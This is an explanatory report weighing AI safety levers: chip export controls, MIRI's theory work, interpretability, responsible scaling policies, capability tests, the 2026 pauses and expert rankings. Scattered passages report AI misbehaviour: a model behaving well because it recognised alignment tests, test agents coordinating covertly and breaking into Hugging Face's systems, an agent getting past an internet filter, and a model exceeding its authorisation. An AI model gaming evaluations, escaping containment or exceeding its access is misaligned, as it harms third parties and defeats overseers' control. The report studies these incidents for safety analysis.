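American controls on exports of advanced AI chips have been in force since 2022, long enough to apply all seven tests to them. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run their models, so in theory, restricting China's supply makes Chinese models less capable or delays them. For the controls to work as an AI safety measure, American developers would also have to use their lead to be more careful.

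*Does Chinese AI depend on these chips?* The best evidence comes from UnemploymentLabs, an American research group that studied models with published weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training it, in a pattern that depends on the chip they use, and some of these numbers survive training. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) adds that a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers tested from one DeepSeek model, while an older chip could not reproduce them.

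The study doesn't rule out that the developers created the starting numbers on Blackwell chips and then trained the models on others, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November. But if the finding holds, these companies went to some trouble to use restricted chips, which is one of the four signs of a binding constraint. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, notes that it also raises doubts about whether the controls work.

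*Can Chinese companies get round the controls?* They can do so in several ways, including smuggling. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that trade figures are consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. Companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which has generally been legal. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think tank's estimate that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

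Stockpiles help too, because chips aren't used up the way fuel is. A company that bought chips before a ban can keep using them, although they fall further behind the newest ones. Companies can also train models more efficiently. If a better method halves the computing power a model needs, a developer can build it with half the chips. But American developers can use the same methods with more chips, so efficiency does more to help China reach a given level than to help it overtake them.

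*Can the controls reduce supply enough?* The supply chain is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips in question, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. China's production was small in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports a congressman's estimate that China's main chipmaker would produce 200,000 of one leading Huawei AI chip that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The comparison is rough because it covers only one Chinese chip and assumes that production had not grown. But the gap is wide enough that the controls could make a large difference if the US enforced them.

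*Can the US keep up the pressure?* So far it hasn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened rules first issued in October 2022. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20, which the US later banned and then allowed again in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that officials approved 879,000 chips in six months, more than four times the congressman's estimate of the Huawei chip's annual production. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million.

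Policy changed again in November 2026. According to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), chip sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A law is harder to reverse than a department's rule, but the proposed ban on Blackwell sales is guaranteed for only 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

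*Would anyone notice if the controls were failing?* They would often notice only after a long delay. Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate more than a year after the period it covered. UnemploymentLabs' method works only on models with published weights. One of the bills would require location trackers on some chips, which could make diversion easier to spot.

The lag between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of whether the controls succeeded. A short lag could mean that the controls failed, or that China would have been ahead without them. Developers can also build on open-weight models from any country, so the lag in models can shrink while the gap in chips stays the same. The chips themselves are a slightly better measure. Soha reports that the latest models studied from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before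 Blackwell. Some of China's leading developers were therefore a chip generation behind others in late 2026, but this doesn't show how many chips any of them had.

*Could the controls backfire?* Critics say they already have, by pushing China to build its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and that American officials eventually decided that selling the H200 could slow that work. The early raids on Schweinfurt likewise prompted the Germans to disperse their ball-bearing production.

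Supporters have two good replies. First, Representative John Moolenaar said in a letter, reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that its next chip would probably be worse. Second, when the US offered the H200, China largely refused deliveries, according to a researcher quoted in The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), who says about 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong. This suggests that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever the US sells, so allowing sales may do little to discourage it from building one. It also means that China's shortage of chips in 2026 was partly its government's choice.

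*Will someone with power put the controls into practice in time?* The US government already has, whereas most AI safety proposals have not been adopted. But its main aims were to protect national security and limit China's military, and it has not required American developers to use any lead for safety work. If they use the lead to move faster, the controls could achieve the government's aims without making AI safer. Governments might also use chips to verify a slowdown, which would be a separate reason to control them.

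The controls probably slow Chinese developers, because smuggling, renting and redesigning all take time and money. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He has a commercial interest in looser rules, but so would anyone the controls were hurting. The evidence is weakest on whether the US will keep the controls and whether slowing Chinese developers makes AI safer. People who favour the controls as a safety measure should therefore spend at least as much effort on those two questions as on closing loopholes.

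### What to write down in advance

Before starting, a proposer should write down what success would look like, when it should be visible, and what result would make them stop. Otherwise they can explain away any result. Supporters of the malaria campaign treated resistance to DDT as a reason to hurry, though it could equally have been a reason to reconsider.

The signs should be unlikely to appear if the plan is failing. Chinese complaints about the controls are weak evidence that the plan is working, because China might also complain about controls that did little harm. A supporter of the November rule could predict that rented foreign chips will supply less than a fifth of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, compared with the third that the think tank expected before the rule. They could also say that they will withdraw their support if Chinese factories are by then making enough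 chips to replace those that the controls withhold. People may disagree about the exact thresholds, but it is better to debate them before the results arrive.

The proposer should also state the minimum effort that would make the test fair. After Schweinfurt, Hansell could still blame the raids rather than the choice of target. If the planners had written down beforehand how many raids they needed and how soon, they would have known by the end of October 1943 that they could not carry out the plan.

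Finally, someone has to track the outcome that matters and have the authority to act on it. The CAST researchers compared deaths while the trial was still running, and stopped the two drugs less than two years after the first patients enrolled. If their rule had been to stop only when the extra heartbeats came back, the trial would have continued.

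## How have AI safety's earlier favoured levers turned out?

Four of AI safety's earlier favoured levers were a mathematical theory of how a safe AI would reason, tools for reading a neural network's internal workings, promises by AI companies to add safeguards or stop once their models became dangerous, and tests to show when that point had come. Their backers seldom wrote down in advance what failure would look like, so it can be hard to tell whether an approach has failed or is just slow. An approach has clearly failed if its backers have given up on its mechanism, or if a date they set has passed without the result. Otherwise its outcome is still undecided, even if the results so far are disappointing.

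### A mathematical theory of aligned agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 by trying to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky and his co-founders assumed that a more intelligent system would be more moral. MIRI (2024) recounts that Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and that around 2003 the institute turned to *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend.

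From 2013, MIRI mainly pursued a research programme called Agent Foundations. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, because they have a theory of loads and materials. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a very capable AI would do, and MIRI hoped to help supply one. The standard theory of rational belief was not enough, partly because it assumes that the truth is among the possibilities an agent considers. Suppose a program predicts coin tosses and considers only two possibilities, that the coin is fair and that it always lands heads. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the program becomes certain that it is fair as soon as it sees a tail, and never learns the pattern. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes one response, infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

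In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second, more engineering-heavy programme. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people, sooner than before. Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well, without anyone choosing what the numbers mean. MIRI wanted a different method, one that would produce AI people could understand from the start. To prevent a catastrophe, MIRI had to find such a method, make it practical, and see someone use it to build AGI before anyone did so by gradient descent.

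In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders can't tell which, because MIRI kept most of the work private. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up mainly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before AGI arrived.

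They stopped after less than four years, whereas WHO ran its malaria campaign for fourteen. The bet was also cheap. MIRI (2024) put its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, so it spent less than $39 million in total over those five years. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about 25 times that amount in 2026.

MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and because policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) held that a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. MIRI thinks its campaign for a halt is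 very unlikely to succeed and doesn't present it as a panacea, but it considers every other plan it knows of even less likely to work.

Defenders of the mathematical work point out that Soares was judging only the 2017 programme. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how researchers discuss agency. That is good evidence that the team influenced researchers, but only indirect evidence that it made AI safer.

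Another defence of alignment research is that hardly anyone has tried it. A reader of MIRI's strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who searched for the ether for decades until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Sudden breakthroughs do happen, but historians of science mostly write about the searches that ended in one, so the example doesn't show how likely they are. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, also disagreed with the new strategy. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than public arguments.

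The 2017 programme failed, by its leaders' own account. It is still unclear whether Agent Foundations will prove useful. Some sympathetic researchers would be happy with its progress if they had a century to finish, but few people in AI safety expect to have that long.

### Reading a network's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the calculations inside it. This matters for safety because an AI that meant to deceive people could give good answers in every test, but researchers who could read its internal workings might still catch it. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of its founders. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's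 goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

When a language model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. In 2023 and 2024 many researchers hoped to untangle the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of patterns:

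x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each *f* is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the feature is present. In a common version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term favours an accurate copy of *x*, and the second, weighted by λ, favours using few features at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would be a recognisable concept, such as flattery or a request for something harmful.

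The formula doesn't guarantee that these are the concepts the network uses. A total of 12 could come from 7 and 5 or from 8 and 4, so a correct total doesn't show which numbers somebody added. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Accurate reconstruction was a poor proxy for understanding, just as suppressing irregular heartbeats was a poor proxy for survival in the CAST trial.

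Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already struggled with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, one of the company's smaller models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the attempt in March 2025. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which used *jailbreaks*, wording that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. They tested the detectors on 3,850 other prompts, with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

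The simplest detector, a *linear probe*, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It performed best and was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted those examples well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

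The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and judged them "unlikely to be a magic bullet", although they had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends them on similar grounds. It argues that the failures came from looking for concepts researchers could already name, and that the method is better at revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, so even this advantage is uncertain.

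In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a broader change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team had dropped its goal of reverse-engineering networks almost completely and would instead work directly on safety problems, checking its progress on practical tasks. The team encourages other researchers who share its goals to make the same change. It also admits to a mistake that the seven tests above might have caught. For much of 2024 it tracked how accurately its autoencoders reconstructed activations and how few features they used, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful.

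Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern of activations linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may have been higher, and subtracting the pattern may also have changed the model in other ways. Still, a crude understanding of the network exposed a problem that the usual tests had missed.

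Other researchers disagreed about whether the change was wise. One critic argued that judging research by its theory of change drives people away from the deepest discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how people would use their theories. The critic also thought much of the field had stopped even trying to solve alignment. A defender replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially without solving alignment. A third commenter had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and blamed its long dominance partly on the field's admiration for a few brilliant people.

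Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what an AI is thinking, is probably dead. The results on sparse autoencoders support him for that method. But Amodei's bet is undecided, because he asked for less than complete understanding and his deadline had not arrived by late 2026. Anthropic still plans to use interpretability in its checks on models that can dramatically speed up AI research.

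### If-then commitments

People can support a company's promise to adopt a safety measure if its AI reaches a stated capability without agreeing how dangerous AI is. Those who think the danger is remote expect the promise never to take effect, while those who think it is close get a safeguard in time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped develop this idea, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt it in September 2023, calling its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he had spent months helping such policies get adopted. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

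Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026).

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an unusually frank assessment of the policy's theory of change:

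| What Anthropic hoped the policy would do | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition for launching models | Worked. They built filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and the third safety level took effect in May 2025 |
| Encourage other companies to adopt similar policies | Largely worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
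| Create agreement about the risks when a model reached a threshold | Mostly failed, because it was unclear whether models had reached the thresholds |
| Get governments to help with measures too difficult for one company | Failed so far, because governments moved slowly and put competitiveness first |

Anthropic was assessing its own work, but outsiders confirm some of the successes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

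The same assessment introduced version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore still promises some measures whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It turned its more demanding promises, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish a detailed assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

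The pledge had been weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival nearly causing a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people had taken the pledge as binding. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and telling him to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), criticised the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

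Yudkowsky reacted by asking people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay was willing to give Yudkowsky credit but asked where he had said so beforehand. The question was fair, because a prediction that nobody can find is poor evidence of foresight. A complete sceptic would also have been wrong about the filters and the 11 other companies.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed such changes if rivals did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund also report an argument for the change based on incentives. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to think that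 honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it probably wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it could be tested. The company acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went ahead. Its version history lists three more revisions to the policy over the next three months. If a company can rewrite a promise every month, outsiders have little assurance about what it will do a year later, even if each change is reasonable.

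A company's promise to build safeguards before launching a more dangerous model has worked at least once. But the promise to stop alone whenever safeguards fell short has failed by the test above, because the company that made it has given it up.

### Dangerous-capability tests as a trigger

An if-then commitment requires someone to check whether its condition has been met. The plan was to test each new model for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A low score would show that the model was safe to release, while a high score would trigger stricter safeguards and give other companies and governments a reason to act.

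Low scores on biology tests were easier to interpret than high ones. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer cite low scores as a reason to think them safe. Passing doesn't show that the models are dangerous either, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skills and materials. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take too long. If a study takes a year and a company releases a stronger model every four months, the results describe a model three generations old.

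Anthropic added the safeguards despite this uncertainty. Suppose they cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worth adding if the chance of that is above 1 per cent, so a company doesn't need proof before protecting its own models. It needs much stronger evidence to persuade a rival that doubts the danger, or a government that fears losing a race. The same tests could therefore trigger safeguards at Anthropic without triggering action across the industry.

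Some tests have also become too easy. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The figure rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a company had promised new safeguards for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, METR's tests could not have shown whether a model had reached that point.

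In 2026 some tests of AI models caused harm. That July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Testing a dangerous ability means letting a model use it, so the tests need containment as good as the safeguards they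 are supposed to trigger.

Companies have nevertheless changed releases because of what they learned about a model. Lawrence Chan's *Have we already lost?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public because people might use it to exploit weaknesses in software. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had removed its references to cyber operations two months earlier, so a threshold fixed in advance probably didn't decide the matter. The company seems to have acted on the evidence of danger alone, which suggests that testing can be valuable even without a formal trigger. It also means that the decision depended on who was running the company at the time.

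### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic argued that no company could reasonably stop alone, OpenAI briefly paused some work alone. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in its safety framework. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

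Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. During a training run, an agent got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped its plan to release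 GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

These decisions are evidence that a single company can pause despite competition, since OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable products while its rivals kept releasing models. But most of the decisions don't fit the pattern of an if-then commitment. A threshold is meant to prompt action before anything goes wrong, and the pauses in training came after agents had already broken into or probed real systems. OpenAI's pause on 7 August fits better, because it was prompted by the possibility that Astra had crossed a threshold. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that it had, and began releasing the model two days later, with its full hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers.

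OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a model from reaching the public. The decision also had a commercial cost, coming only weeks after OpenAI launched the previous version. But the news came from unnamed sources, and outsiders can't tell whether a written rule required the decision or executives thought the model was too risky to sell.

The pauses also don't test the hardest part of the original bet. Anthropic's argument was about a pause long enough for careless rivals to take over, but a company can stop for two weeks and keep its place among the leaders. Two weeks is also short compared with the time it might take to solve a serious alignment problem. Supporters of if-then commitments can reasonably say that companies with safety frameworks were quicker to recognise the danger and stop. Sceptics can reply that any company would pause after its product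 had broken into another firm's computers. Comparing companies with and without such frameworks after similar incidents would help settle this, but there have been too few incidents to compare.

### Chan's retrospective on the 2024 plan

Chan worked on METR's original case for responsible scaling policies. In April 2026 he looked back at the plan that he and many colleagues had followed two years earlier. It combined several of these bets in three stages:

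1. *Buy time.* Companies would promise to slow down or stop if their models became dangerous enough. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to afford a delay.
2. *Get useful work out of AI.* Researchers would make AI systems that could double or triple the pace of research, and find ways to keep them under control. These methods didn't have to work on much more powerful systems.
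3. *Turn that work into solutions.* People would use the AI systems to solve the remaining technical and political problems. Chan thinks this stage received the least effort, because many people hoped to improvise.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies and governments might agree to stop under specific conditions. It also assumed that people couldn't solve alignment in time without help from AI, that fairly weak AI systems could provide that help, and that people could describe the problems clearly enough for those systems to work on them. Its supporters put money and people into Anthropic, capability testing and methods that worked on existing models. They also did preparatory work on approaches that weren't yet feasible, such as full interpretability, in the hope that AI systems would do much of the work later.

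The three stages are complements, since extra time and good methods for using it are each worth little without the other. This makes the neglect of the third stage more worrying than it looks, because the plan would still have depended on that stage even if the first two had succeeded completely.

Chan's list of failures starts with voluntary commitments. He thinks most companies that followed Anthropic wrote weaker or vaguer policies, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may already have broken its own. AI also advanced so fast that he could not rule out nearly complete automation of programming by 2028. The most ambitious technical research, including interpretability, had not produced a major success, and the US government had become hostile to AI safety. Anthropic also employed so much of the field's talent that, in his view, AI safety barely existed outside it. One reader called this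 claim an exaggeration because many safety organisations have no connection with the company.

Two things went better than Chan had expected. In 2024 many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with richer rivals, but by 2026 its best models were competitive with OpenAI's. Improvised methods of aligning and controlling AI had also kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting secretly, many still reasoned in readable text that people could monitor, and Chan had seen no attempt by an AI to sabotage its developer's work. He also thought faster progress had a benefit, because politicians respond better to a real model that finds security holes than to an abstract argument.

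Chan wrote before that summer's incidents, which weaken the second of these reasons for optimism. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a hacking test, so their attack doesn't show that a model would turn on its developer during ordinary work. But they did coordinate through an unauthorised channel, which is harder to reconcile with the view that models are bad at covert action. The pauses make the first stage look slightly less hopeless than it did in April, because a company did stop when the danger became obvious, even though the formal promises were weak.

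A reader also objected that Chan had described "the Constellation Plan", named after a Berkeley research centre where many of its supporters worked, rather than the whole field's plan. Others had deliberately continued to pursue different approaches. MIRI had rejected the plan's first assumption and had been campaigning for a halt since 2023. Chan's list of failures has little bearing on that campaign, except that a hostile US government makes a halt harder to achieve.

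## How do funders and researchers rank rival priorities?

The four bets above competed for the same small pool of people and donations. Anyone choosing between them wants to know how much good the next dollar would do in each. Nobody can measure that directly, so funders ask experts, build models, rely on their staff's judgement or break the question into parts that are easier to estimate.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

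Karnofsky developed the best-known method around 2013, while choosing causes for what later became Open Philanthropy. It considers how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these factors into ratios, which 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, adopted. Pablo (2022) sets them out in a wiki entry:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
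- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels both percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

This is true by definition, so it can't be wrong, but it helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the answer. In practice people usually assume that tractability stays about the same as spending grows. Returns are then logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. If a problem is worth *S* units of good, *x* dollars have gone into it and *k* is its tractability, then:

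Share solved = k × ln(x) + a constant

Value of the next dollar = S × k / x

Suppose solving problem A is worth 100 units and solving problem B is worth 300. A has $10 million in funding and B has $200 million. For either problem, 1 per cent more spending solves another 0.1 per cent of it. An extra $100,000 raises spending on A by 1 per cent, which is worth 0.1 units. The same money raises spending on B by only 0.05 per cent, which is worth 0.015 units. The money therefore does about 6.7 times as much good on A, although B is three times as important.

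This advantage shrinks as A receives more money. Once spending on A reaches about $67 million, the next dollar does equal good on either problem. A funder with more to give should then put $3 into B for every $1 into A, in proportion to their importance.

The answer changes if the work produces results only above a minimum scale. Suppose spending on A achieves nothing until the total reaches $50 million, and then delivers all the progress the formula predicts for a rise from $10 million to $50 million. A $5 million gift to A would then achieve nothing, whereas the same gift to B would produce about 0.7 units. But a donor with $40 million could take A to the threshold and gain 16 units, about three times what that money would achieve on B. If others have brought A to $45 million, the last $5 million produces all 16 units, so being less neglected has made A a better choice. Inspecting data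 centres for an international agreement might work like this, since inspectors who can visit only half of them may be unable to verify anything.

Returns can also be linear, with each dollar solving the same share of the problem until it is solved. Past spending then doesn't matter, and Pablo notes that it may be enough to consider two factors, the problem's importance and the share of it that an extra dollar solves.

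For reasons like these, some people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the best ways of doing good, think neglectedness gets too much attention. *Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours for this. *tlevin's quick takes* says, with deliberate exaggeration, that the concept has been a disaster for the movement, and recommends looking directly at a cause's importance and its tractability at the current margin, though it accepts that neglectedness may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes. Neglect can also be a warning, because a problem may receive little money when nobody knows how to spend it well. If A were only a seventh as tractable as B, B would be the better choice.

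According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, people choose a broad cause mostly for its importance, while disagreements within a cause tend to be about tractability. In AI safety, for example, MIRI and Anthropic both take the risk of catastrophe seriously but disagree about what could prevent it.

### What 53 experts thought in early 2025

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to replace guesses about tractability with expert ratings. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked in universities, and most of the rest in industry or non-profits.

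Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage. The other, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Because the tractability statement was about extra money, it already covered neglectedness. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

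The top ten were as follows, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
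| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Estimating hacking threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
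| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

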